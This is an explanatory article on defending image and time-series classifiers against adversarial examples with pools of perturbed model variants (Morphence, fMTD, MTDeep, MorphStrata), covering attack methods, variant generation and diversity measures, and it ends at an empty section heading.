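# Pools of varied models built from one classifier as a defense against adversarial examples

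## Why a fixed classifier is easy to attack, and what a model pool changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labeled examples. A trained network can correctly classify nearly every ordinary photograph and still fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies it.

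Much of the work on this problem tries to harden a single network. Another approach uses a *model pool* instead. The defender derives several accurate but slightly different *variants* from one trained classifier, the *base model*, and deploys them together to answer prediction queries. From time to time, the defender replaces the pool with a new one. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) is the best-known system of this kind.

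The formal definition is short. Write f for the classifier and x for an input that f assigns to its true label y. Then x' = x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x') ≠ y and ‖δ‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change δ. A common choice is the maximum norm, L∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Others are L2, the straight-line length of δ, and L0, the number of pixels changed. The bound ε is a proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing. Data other than images needs a different proxy. Amich and Eshete point out that an altered piece of malware, for example, must still behave as malware. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

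In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labeled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that a human eye cannot tell the two pictures apart.

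Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the failure to the way small changes to many pixels add up. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε, and a 224 by 224 color photograph has about 150,000 values. They hypothesized that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

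### Three routes to an adversarial example

In a white-box attack the attacker has the whole model, weights included. That gives access to the gradient, which shows for each pixel how a small change would raise or lower the model's loss (its error score). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the source of the gibbon, takes one step along the signs of that gradient:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

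Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step several times and moves the result back within the permitted distance from x if it goes outside, as *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes. The C&W attack instead looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model give the label the attacker wants. It minimizes ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g is a penalty that stays positive until the model gives that label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report that their attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defense that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

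An attacker without a model's weights can still send it inputs and read its outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide these black-box query attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's numerical outputs, and decision-based ones, which need only the final label. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a score-based attack, queries the model on many copies of an input, each with small random changes, and uses the scores to estimate which direction to move the input. Query attacks can succeed with few queries. The attack in *Guessing Smart* (2018) used 346 to alter a photograph of a person so that Google's Cloud Vision service labeled it a bear. The alteration was visible, but faint enough that someone not looking for it could miss it.

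In the remaining route, the attacker crafts the example on a substitute model, without contacting the target during crafting, and relies on *transfer*, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. The substitute can be any network trained for the same task, or a deliberate copy of the target. Copycat, a copying method that Amich and Eshete used in their tests, sends images to the target, records the returned labels and trains a new network on the labeled images. The attacker then runs FGSM or C&W on the copy, with full access to its weights.

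Whether an adversarial image made against one model also fools another depends on the attack as much as on the models. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images against ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. An iterated form of FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, only 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. Plain one-step FGSM did worse on ResNet-50 (49.2%) but better on VGG-16 (54.6%). A more elaborate method, GRA, fooled the three models 97.5%, 84.6% and 46.3% of the time, respectively. A better attack can therefore reduce the disagreement between variants that a pool defense relies on.

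### Adversarial training and its price

The obvious repair is to show the model adversarial examples during training, with their correct labels. This is *adversarial training*. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they made afresh against the current weights as training went on:

½ L(f(x), y) + ½ L(f(x'), y).

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made against the original model fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made against the trained model fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

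In that early experiment, the error on unaltered digits also fell slightly. Later defenders mostly report a loss of *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. In the 2021 experiments of Amich and Eshete, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a digit classifier from 99.72% to 97.17%. It lowered that of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, from 83.63% to 75.37%. The losses were this large partly because they trained against changes of up to 0.5 per pixel value, which on MNIST is half the range from black to white. The training also did not protect against every attack, as the adversarially trained digit classifier still got nothing right under the C&W attack.

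### The case for a moving target

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that even if adversarial training worked far better than it does, an attacker who found one mistake could keep sending the same input, and a deterministic model would give the same wrong answer for as long as it stayed in service. Researchers usually score a defense by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This average doesn't account for repeated inputs because it treats every attempt as a new random draw.

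The crudest version of this needs no perturbation at all. The attacker sends ordinary test images until one comes back wrong and then repeats that one. If the classifier's error rate is r, the first mistake takes 1/r queries on average, so over m queries the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m.

If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on only 2% of images, an attacker finds the first mistake after about 50 queries and can then repeat it, for an error rate of about 99.5% over 10,000 queries. To keep the attacker's rate to 5%, the classifier would have to err on only about one ordinary image in 10,000. Goodfellow thought such accuracy was impossible for many tasks, even in principle, and adversarial training does not generally reduce the error rate on ordinary images.

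Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on how many attempts the setting allows. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door can't try many times. But an attacker with anonymous accounts can keep uploading fake images to a detector until one passes, and one may be all they need.

Randomness alone doesn't protect a fixed model. Goodfellow considered a model that draws its answer to each input from a fixed probability distribution. This makes the attack harder, because an input that fools the model once may not fool it again, and the attacker has to track how often each candidate works. But if some wrong class is more probable than the true one for even one input, sending that input repeatedly produces errors more than half the time. Goodfellow called any fixed model, random or not, a "sitting duck", and concluded that the model has to keep changing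 after deployment.

His toy demonstration was a classifier that stores every input and returns no answer when one is repeated. This defeats the attack above, which no fixed model can do unless its error rate is zero. It fails against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. He offered it only as proof that changing a model's behavior can help, and doubted this would be enough without other measures, such as limits on how many queries a user may send.

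### From network security to model pools

A *moving target defense* keeps changing the system an attacker is studying. Typical examples are changing a machine's IP address, so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date, and rearranging where a program sits in memory. The designer has to decide what to change, how to change it and when. Security engineers had the idea well before anyone applied it to classifiers. In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) find forerunners in the fault-tolerant software of the 1970s. They date the field's fast growth from 2009, when the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program in the United States took up the idea.

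*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied this to neural networks. It uses networks with different designs, three for MNIST and six for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and draws one at random for each query. Equal odds can leave the defender worse off than a single good network would, because the most vulnerable networks are then drawn as often as the others. *MTDeep* therefore sets the odds by solving a game in which the attacker eventually learns them.

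Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, considered a pool of a few networks, all known to the attacker, a weak form of moving target defense because one altered image might fool all of them. They were worried about cars, because a manufacturer installs the same network in every vehicle and doesn't change it until the next software update. An attacker can therefore buy one car, extract the network and study it. Their system, fMTD (later called DeepMTD), runs inside each vehicle. When the computer is idle, it adds random noise to the base model's weights and retrains the results into variants that differ from car to car. Adversarial examples made against the base model still fooled a new variant 7% to 17% of the time, so fMTD runs several variants, returns the majority's answer and treats strong disagreement among them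 as a sign of attack.

EI-MTD followed in 2020. As Amich and Eshete describe it, EI-MTD trains small "student" models (variants, in the terms used here) to imitate a large teacher model in the cloud, then schedules them on devices with little computing power using a game like MTDeep's. Like fMTD, Morphence (2021) adds noise to the base model and retrains. It also gives each pool a *query budget*, Q_max. Once a pool has answered that many queries, a new pool prepared in advance replaces it.

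### Where randomness enters

These systems can be random in three ways. The defender can make the variants randomly, for example by adding noise to the weights, so that even an attacker who knows the full method can't rebuild the pool. The system can randomly select a variant, or a combination of variants, to answer a query. The defender can also replace the pool with newly drawn random variants, or replace it at times the attacker can't predict.

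A defense can create its variants randomly but still choose among them deterministically. Morphence returns the prediction of its most confident variant, and within one pool each variant's confidence depends only on the input. The same image therefore gets the same answer until the pool expires, and a successful adversarial example keeps working until then. The majority vote in fMTD is just as repeatable between updates. MTDeep instead picks a network at random for each query, from a set whose designs the attacker knows.

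Goodfellow's argument applies to both arrangements. Drawing a model at random from a pool that never changes is an instance of his fixed random model, and an input that fools most of the pool will succeed on most tries. Replacing the pool can make a known adversarial example useless, but only if the example doesn't transfer to the new variants.

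## Making accurate variants of one network

Variants have to make different mistakes, but each one also has to be about as accurate as the base model. These aims conflict because a large change to a trained network's weights produces a very different but usually inaccurate classifier, while a tiny change produces almost the same classifier. Training every variant from random weights would avoid the conflict, but it takes longer, and a defender who replaces pools regularly would have to repeat it for each new pool. Morphence and several related systems therefore start from the base model's weights, perturb them, and train further to recover the lost accuracy.

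### Adding noise to the weights

Amich and Eshete begin each variant by adding a random number to every weight of the base model:

θᵢ = θ_b + zᵢ.

Here θ_b stands for the base model's weights, θᵢ for the weights of variant i, and zᵢ for a list of independent random numbers, one per weight. The numbers come from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale λ, whose density is

(1 / 2λ) · exp(−|z| / λ).

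The curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The average size of the noise is λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight moves up or down by 0.1 on average, and about 5% of the weights move by more than 0.3. Each variant uses new random draws, so the defender can make as many different variants as they want with a single value of λ.

Amich and Eshete chose this distribution because its exponential form makes a bound on the disturbance easy to calculate, but the procedure never uses the bound. They found workable values of λ by trial and error. They also used one λ for the whole network, so noise that barely changes a large weight can be much larger than a small weight.

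More noise moves the variant's decisions further from the base model's, but above a certain level, λ_max, retraining no longer restores the accuracy. No formula gives λ_max, so Amich and Eshete approximated it by raising λ step by step and generating a pool of four variants at each value until retraining failed. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell as λ rose, and they chose 0.1 as a compromise between keeping accuracy and reducing transfer. On CIFAR-10 they chose 0.05, mainly because of how the pool performed under different attacks. λ_max depends on the network, the data and how much lost accuracy the defender will accept, so a defender with a different base model has to search again.

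### Retraining on different versions of the data

Even small noise can ruin a network's accuracy, so each variant needs more training. If the variants all trained on the base model's original images, they would become more like the base model again. Amich and Eshete therefore gave each variant its own version of the training set, with the images shifted or rotated by a random amount.

A transformed image is valid only if its original label still fits. For example, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. The researchers used transformations that others had already validated, and also checked whether the base model still recognized each transformed image. This check may limit how different the variants can become. If the researchers discarded the images that failed it, the variants learned only from images that the base model already classified correctly.

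Training continues until accuracy stops improving. Every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the program compares the variant's accuracy with its accuracy at the previous check, and stops if the difference is below a small threshold. It then applies an acceptance test:

acc(base) − acc(variant) ≤ max_acc_loss.

The defender sets max_acc_loss, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. If a variant's accuracy drops by more than this, the program goes back to the base model, draws new noise with a smaller λ and retrains. It repeats this until a variant is accurate enough. Amich and Eshete attribute a failure to training getting stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small step improves even though much better weights exist elsewhere. More training from the same point would not help, so the program reduces the noise instead.

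Their pseudocode uses accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop and whether to accept a variant. It denotes this set by the same symbol as the 5,000 test images used for the published results. If these were the same images, the published clean accuracy is slightly too high, because the program kept only variants that did well on them. Song and colleagues, who built fMTD, avoided this problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by setting aside 5,000 training images for such checks.

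### Adversarially training only some of the variants

A variant made this way has been trained only on ordinary images. An attacker's example may fail against the variant because the example was made for another model, but a new attack can still succeed on the first attempt. Morphence therefore adversarially trains p of its n variants.

For each of the p variants, the program attacks the images in that variant's own transformed training set, mixes the altered images with unaltered ones, and trains the variant on the mixture. Amich and Eshete made the altered images with PGD and C&W for MNIST, but used only PGD for CIFAR-10 to save time. Training stops when accuracy on adversarial test images levels off.

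The program then checks clean accuracy again. If the variant has lost more than max_acc_loss, the program trains it on unaltered images until the drop in accuracy is within the limit. This can undo some of the adversarial training, and the pseudocode does not then recheck robust accuracy. A variant could therefore pass every check and be less robust than it was when adversarial training ended.

Adversarially training only p of the n variants leaves the other n − p about as accurate as the base model. The defender had two simpler options, but both reduce every variant's accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarially training the base model once, before adding any noise, takes the least compute, but every variant inherits the loss of accuracy. Adversarially training all n variants takes more compute and has the same drawback.

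This division works only if a suitable selection rule decides which variant answers. Morphence returns the answer of the most confident variant. Amich and Eshete expected variants trained on clean images to be more confident on ordinary images, and adversarially trained ones to do better on altered images. If the system instead picked a variant at random, a pool with p = 9 and n = 10 would send 90% of ordinary queries to adversarially trained variants, and most of the accuracy loss would return.

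They found no formula for p either. In pools of four, they tried every value from zero to four. As p rose, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, but robust accuracy under most attacks improved. They judged p = 3 a practical compromise.

### Settings and clean accuracy

For the main experiments, Amich and Eshete generated five pools of ten variants for each dataset. Each pool classified 1,000 of the 5,000 test images. The table compares the pools' clean accuracy with that of the base model and a single adversarially trained network.

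| Dataset | n | λ | p | Base model | Morphence | One adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.72% | 99.04% | 97.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.05 | 8 | 83.63% | 84.64% | 75.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.05 | 9 | 83.63% | 82.65% | 75.37% |

On MNIST, Morphence misclassified 48 of the 5,000 images and the base model misclassified 14. Amich and Eshete describe the result as on a par with the base model. Accuracy fell by only 0.68 percentage points, but the base model made so few errors that this drop more than tripled them. The adversarially trained network made far more errors than Morphence, roughly 140.

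On CIFAR-10, pools of ten with eight adversarially trained variants (p = 8) classified about 50 more images correctly than the base model, while those with nine (p = 9) classified about 50 fewer, a difference of two percentage points. This suggests that the few remaining clean-trained variants account for much of the accuracy on ordinary images, as the selection rule was designed to achieve. The gain at p = 8 may come from the variants' extra training on shifted and rotated images rather than from using a pool, since such training often improves a classifier by itself. Amich and Eshete did not give a single network the same extra training for comparison.

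Amich and Eshete warn in the instructions for their published code that generating and retraining the adversarially trained variants can take several hours, and they offer finished pools for download. The generation command limits changes to each pixel to 0.3 by default, but the paper gives 0.5 for adversarial training, so someone who runs the command unchanged may not get the pools that the paper describes.

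### Noise scaled to each layer

Song and colleagues also disturb the base model and retrain it, but they fit the noise to the network. For each weight matrix M, fMTD draws the noise uniformly from the interval

[w · min(M), w · max(M)],

where w sets the intensity. If the weights in a matrix run from −0.5 to 0.5, then w = 0.1 gives noise between −0.05 and 0.05. A matrix with smaller weights gets smaller noise, so the disturbance is more even across the network than with Morphence's single λ.

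Retraining uses the original images and stops when accuracy on the held-out images has not improved for five epochs. The program then keeps the weights from the best epoch. The variants differ only because of the noise and the randomness of training. Song and colleagues recognized that a variant might return to the base model, but thought this very unlikely with enough noise, because a network with so many weights can reach similar accuracy with many different sets of weights.

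Starting from the base model saved a lot of training. With w between 0.1 and 0.3, retraining took 11 to 13 epochs on MNIST, compared with 23 from random weights. It took 11 to 18 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 44, and 12 or 13 on a 43-class set of German traffic signs, compared with 22. More noise generally meant more epochs. A Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, made 20 variants of the traffic sign classifier in about 45 minutes, so a car could make them while charging overnight.

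The variants were about as accurate as the base model. On CIFAR-10 the base model scored 79.62% and single variants about 80%, and on all three datasets the pool's majority vote matched or slightly beat the base model. Pools trained from random weights were more accurate by less than two percentage points, but they also resisted attacks on the base model better. Song and colleagues still preferred to start from the base model for cars, because a manufacturer's network may need more data and time to train from random weights than a car has available, and it may contain manual adjustments by experts that new training would lose.

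### Distillation and mixing layers

A variant can also learn from the base model's outputs instead of starting from its weights. *EI-MTD* (2022) trains small variants to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher model, a method called knowledge distillation. Those outputs are usually probabilities for all the classes, so a variant learns, for example, that a certain truck looks somewhat like a car. The variants can differ in design from the teacher. To keep variants accurate and different from one another, Morphence uses different training images, while EI-MTD adds a term to the training loss. According to Amich and Eshete, EI-MTD's variants also inherit the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes in the teacher, which Morphence tries to avoid by hardening only some variants.

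Storage also limits pool size, since ten variants take up ten times the space of one. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by recombining layers. The method keeps M networks of the same design, each with L layers, and builds a variant by taking each layer in turn from a randomly chosen network. This gives Mᴸ possible variants, so two VGG-16 networks, which have 16 layers with weights each, give 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

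Layers from separately trained networks would not normally work together, because each layer learns to use the outputs of the layer before it. Lee and colleagues therefore train the combinations from the start. At each step they draw three combinations and update them together, so as to reduce the squared error of their average prediction. With F for the average of K predictions f₁, …, f_K, and y for the correct answer, that error splits into two parts:

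(y − F)² = (1/K) Σ (y − f_k)² − (1/K) Σ (f_k − F)².

The first part is the average error of the individual combinations, and the second measures how much they disagree. For a given level of individual error, more disagreement makes the total error smaller. Lee and colleagues conclude that this training guarantees diversity, which is too strong, because the total error is zero with no disagreement if all three combinations give the same correct answer.

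They used only two networks and averaged the predictions of ten random combinations for each test image. With ResNet-50, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.1% for a single network to 96.7%. With VGG-16 it rose from 92.1% to 93.7%, and results on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers also improved slightly. Some of this gain probably comes from averaging ten predictions instead of using one. But the method clearly preserves accuracy on networks much stronger than Morphence's CIFAR-10 classifier. That classifier was 83.63% accurate, so it is unclear whether adding noise and retraining would work as well on a better one.

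The pool is also less varied than the number of combinations suggests. With two networks, any two random combinations share half their layers on average, and an attacker who obtains both networks has every variant. The method doesn't start from a trained base model, so a defender who wants an entirely new pool has to train again from random weights.

### Noise in one part of a Transformer

In *MorphStrata* (June 2026), Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues asked whether it matters where in a network the noise goes. They applied a Morphence-like method to forecasting, with a base model that predicts the next values from a series of past measurements. The model is a Transformer, a network built around attention, which lets each point in a sequence draw on information from the others.

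They divide the Transformer's weights into groups by function: the layer that reads the input, the attention weights, the feed-forward layers that process each point separately, the normalization settings that keep values in a stable range, and the layer that produces the forecast. Each variant gets noise in only one group:

θᵢ = θ_b + mᵢ ⊙ zᵢ.

The mask mᵢ is a list with ones for the weights in the chosen group and zeros for all others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A second pool, made for comparison, has the same kind of noise added to every weight.

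Although Bhardwaj and colleagues present the second pool as the Morphence baseline, it differs from Morphence in several ways. They describe Morphence's noise as Gaussian, whereas Amich and Eshete used Laplace noise. For the same standard deviation, Laplace noise moves about 1.4% of weights by more than three standard deviations, against 0.3% for Gaussian noise. Neither paper compares the two, so it is unknown whether this difference still matters after retraining. Bhardwaj and colleagues also leave out the transformed training data, adversarially train every variant and never replace the pool. At prediction time they average several randomly chosen variants instead of using the most confident one. The experiment therefore compares two places to put noise and doesn't test Morphence itself.

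They used three datasets: hourly weather in Jena, Germany; the electricity load on one meter, recorded every 15 minutes (ECL); and the energy use of household appliances, recorded every 10 minutes (AEP). They measured root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual value, and averaged it over 30 randomized trials. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, which works like PGD but starts from the unaltered input. The table gives the errors at the largest permitted change, 0.5 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1.

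| Dataset | Attack | Base model | Noise everywhere | Noise in one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Jena | BIM | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Jena | PGD | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| ECL | FGSM | 0.298 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
| ECL | BIM | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| ECL | PGD | 0.396 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| AEP | FGSM | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| AEP | BIM | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
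| AEP | PGD | 3.865 | 0.083 | 0.079 |

Adding noise to one part of the network gave a consistent gain only on AEP, where it had the lowest error under every attack at every strength. Bhardwaj and colleagues highlight a 97.97% reduction in error there under BIM, measured against the undefended base model. Compared with adding noise everywhere, the reduction was about 0.3% under BIM, 4% under FGSM and 5% under PGD. The base model's error of 3.865 is also easy to reduce. The energy values in the training data run from 0 to 1, so limiting forecasts to that range would have removed most of the error.

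On ECL the results were mixed. On Jena, noise in one part did much worse under FGSM, with a larger error than even the undefended base model at all four attack strengths. With two artificial datasets from the appendix included, noise in one part beat noise everywhere in 28 of 60 conditions. An earlier version of the work, Bhardwaj's (2025) master's project *Layer-Specific Perturbations for Generating Morphence Students in Time-Series Moving Target Defense*, covered only Jena and ECL and was more favorable. Bhardwaj judged noise in one part competitive or superior under BIM and PGD at most attack strengths. In the 2026 results for those two datasets, it did better in 7 of the 16 BIM and PGD comparisons, and the two methods never differed by more than 6%.

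Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. Temperatures in Jena follow strong, regular cycles, and heavily disturbing one component might damage what the network has learned about them. Appliance use is less regular and depends less on the distant past. Their results on artificial data only partly support this explanation. On an irregular series meant to resemble appliance use, adding noise to one part worked better than adding it everywhere under FGSM, but slightly worse under BIM and PGD. On a regular series, adding noise to one part gave an error under PGD more than 50% higher than adding it everywhere.

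They also report that the defense worked better where the variants' weights were further apart. AEP was the only dataset on which noise in one part increased that distance for all three attacks, by 9% to 34%. But adversarial training probably affects the distance more than the initial noise does. On Jena, the average distance between variants with noise everywhere was 12.6 after training against BIM and 73.1 after training against PGD, although the kind of noise was the same.

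The results under attack are less certain because Bhardwaj and colleagues do not state which model's gradients they used to compute the attacks, though the appendix lists the step sizes and limits. They define the attacker as someone who maximizes the average error over the whole pool. If they used the base model's gradients instead, the results show only how well attacks on the base model transfer to the variants. On AEP, strengthening the BIM attack from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the base model's error from 0.31 to 3.86, while the error of the pool with noise in one part stayed at about 0.078. Attacks on the base model would produce this pattern, but so might the adversarial training, because each pool was trained on the same attack it later faced. The comparison did not include an adversarially trained Transformer without a pool, so it cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect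 of the pool.

Their FGSM is also unusual because it first adds random noise up to the full permitted size, then takes one gradient step of 0.02. At a limit of 0.5, most of the change is random, so the FGSM results mainly measure resistance to noise.

The measurements of time and memory are clearer. Restricting the noise to one part of the network added less than 1.1% to the total time in all nine combinations of dataset and attack, though it raised peak graphics memory by up to 24%. Making the pool took between 6 and 91 times as long as training the base model. On AEP, the base model trained in under two minutes, while making a pool hardened against PGD took 159 minutes. Most of that time went into adversarial training, which computes new attacks for every variant. Adversarially training only some of the variants, as Morphence does, would therefore save far more time than any change to how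 the noise is added.

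## What it means for two variants to differ, and how difference is measured

A defender needs to know whether an input that fools one variant also fools the others. The distance between weights, which Bhardwaj and colleagues linked to better defense, is the easiest measure of how varied a pool is, but exactly the same inputs can fool two networks with very different weights.

Other measures, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) calls functional measures, compare what the networks do. The survey sorts them by how much detail they need. Some need only the predicted labels, some need the scores for every class, and others need gradients or adversarial examples. This last group comes closest to answering the defender's question, but it takes more computation and its results depend on the attack used.

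### Distance between weights

The usual distance between two variants with the same design is the straight-line distance between their lists of weights:

d(θᵢ, θⱼ) = √ Σₖ (θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)².

Here k runs over all the weights. Calculating the distance requires no data or attacks, but the result means little unless the size of the network is known. If two variants each receive independent Laplace noise of scale λ on N weights, the distance between them before retraining is about 2λ√N. With λ = 0.1, that is about 63 for a network with 100,000 weights and about 630 for one with ten million.

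A more serious problem is that many different lists of weights describe the same function. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 3x₁) − max(0, 4x₂).

Suppose a network has two hidden units, the first with input weights (3, 0) and output weight 1, and the second with input weights (0, 4) and output weight −1. Swapping the units along with their weights doesn't change the network's output for any input, because the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order. But the distance between the two lists of weights is √58, or about 7.6, which is more than the distance from the original list to a network with all weights at zero (about 5.2). A layer of 256 hidden units has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ such orderings. A pool of reordered copies could therefore have large distances between its members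 and give no protection, since every adversarial example would transfer.

Adding noise and then retraining is unlikely to produce an exact reordering, but it can still move weights in directions that barely affect the output, and those movements add fully to the distance. A small distance can also mislead. Adding 20 to the constant term for "cat" in the last layer moves a network by only 20, yet the network will then label every image a cat if no other class score ever exceeded the cat score by that much before the change.

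### Disagreement on clean inputs

Disagreement is the share of unaltered test inputs to which two models give different labels:

dis(i, j) = (1/N) · (number of inputs x with fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x)).

N is now the number of test inputs. Disagreement is zero for a reordered copy, as it should be, but accuracy limits how large it can be. Two models with error rates rᵢ and rⱼ must disagree on at least |rᵢ − rⱼ| of the inputs and can't disagree on more than rᵢ + rⱼ. In the MNIST pool of Sengupta and colleagues, a convolutional network scored 99.1% and a hierarchical recurrent network, which processes an image as a sequence, scored 98.7%, so they could differ on at most 2.2% of the digits. The survey lists two versions of disagreement that correct for error rates, including one that rescales it between its lowest and highest possible values. Both require the true labels.

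The second hard case, which no such correction fixes, is two models that disagree on clean inputs but still share adversarial examples. Suppose two classifiers label photographs "day" or "night" by their average brightness, measured from 0 to 1. Classifier A labels a photograph "day" above 0.50, and classifier B does so above 0.55. If a fifth of the photographs fall between the two thresholds, the classifiers disagree on 20% of clean inputs. An attacker who can darken a picture by 0.12 can still take a daytime photograph from 0.60 to 0.48 and fool both. The classifiers disagree only because their thresholds differ, and the attack still works on both because the picture has to change in the same direction to fool either one.

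Two networks can also agree on ordinary inputs but differ on adversarial ones. Sengupta and colleagues attacked the recurrent network with FGSM and fooled it on 90.4% of the test digits. The same altered digits fooled the convolutional network only 25.4% of the time, although the two networks agreed on nearly all unaltered digits.

### Similarity of loss gradients

A white-box attacker uses variant A's gradient to find the direction that raises A's loss fastest. Whether the same step also raises B's loss depends on the angle between the two gradients at that input. The cosine of the angle is

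cos(A, B) = (∇L_A · ∇L_B) / (‖∇L_A‖ ‖∇L_B‖).

A short step of length r along variant A's loss gradient changes variant B's loss by approximately r · ‖∇L_B‖ · cos(A, B), where cos(A, B) is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. At a cosine of 1, the step works as well against B as a step of the same length along B's own gradient. At 0 it has almost no effect on B, and at negative values it lowers B's loss. For a pool, the measure is the average cosine over all pairs of variants.

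This measure handles both hard cases. A reordered copy has the same gradient as the original, so the cosine is 1. With a standard loss, the cosine is also 1 for the day and night classifiers, because changing the brightness evenly is the most efficient attack on either.

A low cosine between gradients is harder to interpret. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, studied attacks that craft an adversarial example on several substitute models at once. The substitutes' gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0062 among three models and 0.0055 among four. An attack built on the four still fooled four defended networks 35.2% of the time on average. The cosines were measured only among the substitutes, so 35.2% is not the transfer rate between models with a cosine of 0.0055.

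Even so, a cosine this small can matter because images have so many pixel values. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes all 150,000 values of an image by that amount, the total change has a straight-line length of about 24. With a cosine of 0.006, that change moves the image about 0.15 in the direction that raises B's loss fastest. The cosine between two random directions in a space that large averages zero and rarely goes beyond 0.005 either way, so an average of 0.006 is also more alignment than chance would usually produce.

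The gradient also describes the model only close to one input. PGD recalculates it after every step, and two models whose gradients differ at the original image may have more similar gradients a few steps away. Some networks have almost no gradient at images they classify very confidently, so the cosine there compares two directions that are mostly rounding error, even though a larger change to the image might fool both models.

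### Average transfer rate

A more direct test is to make adversarial examples for one variant and try them on the others. Amich and Eshete average the results over all ordered pairs of the n variants:

average transfer rate = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} N(i→j) / N(i).

N(i) is the number of adversarial examples that fool variant i, and N(i→j) is the number of those that also fool variant j. The formula counts each pair in both directions because the transfer rates often differ. In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, examples made for the adversarially trained network transferred about twice as often as those made for the original.

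Suppose a pool has three variants, and an attacker has ten examples that fool each one.

| Ten examples that fool | Also fool A | Also fool B | Also fool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | | 5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | |

The average transfer rate is

(0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 6 = 3.8 / 6 ≈ 0.63.

The rate is exactly 1 for a pool of reordered copies. It is also high for the day and night classifiers if the attacker makes the largest change allowed. But if the attacker darkens a daytime photograph to just below B's threshold of 0.55, B fails and A does not. The rate therefore depends on the size of the change as well as on the models, and Amich and Eshete measured different rates for different attacks on the same pool.

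An average over pairs also doesn't show how many variants a single input can fool at once. Of A's ten examples, six fool B and eight fool C, so between four and six must be joint adversarial examples that fool all three variants. The average would be 0.63 regardless of the exact number. It also doesn't show that A and C share most of their weaknesses while B is somewhat different.

The transfer rate also doesn't reflect how hard the variants are to fool. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images fools variant A 900 times and an adversarially trained variant B only ten times, and all ten examples that fool B also fool A. Transfer from B to A is then 100%, and this figure counts as much in the average as one based on hundreds of examples. Making a variant harder to fool can therefore raise the average transfer rate, because the few examples that still fool it may be strong enough to fool all the other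 variants.

Amich and Eshete's definition counts every altered test image that a variant misclassifies, including images it already misclassified before the alteration. An image that two variants misclassify both before and after the alteration therefore counts as transfer, even if the attack contributed nothing. Their CIFAR-10 base model was wrong on about 16% of clean images, so this could raise the rate noticeably. They also define the counts over a single set of altered images. If the attacker made that set against the base model, the rate measures how much the variants' failures overlap on those images and may miss examples that someone could make for a particular variant.

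### Differential immunity

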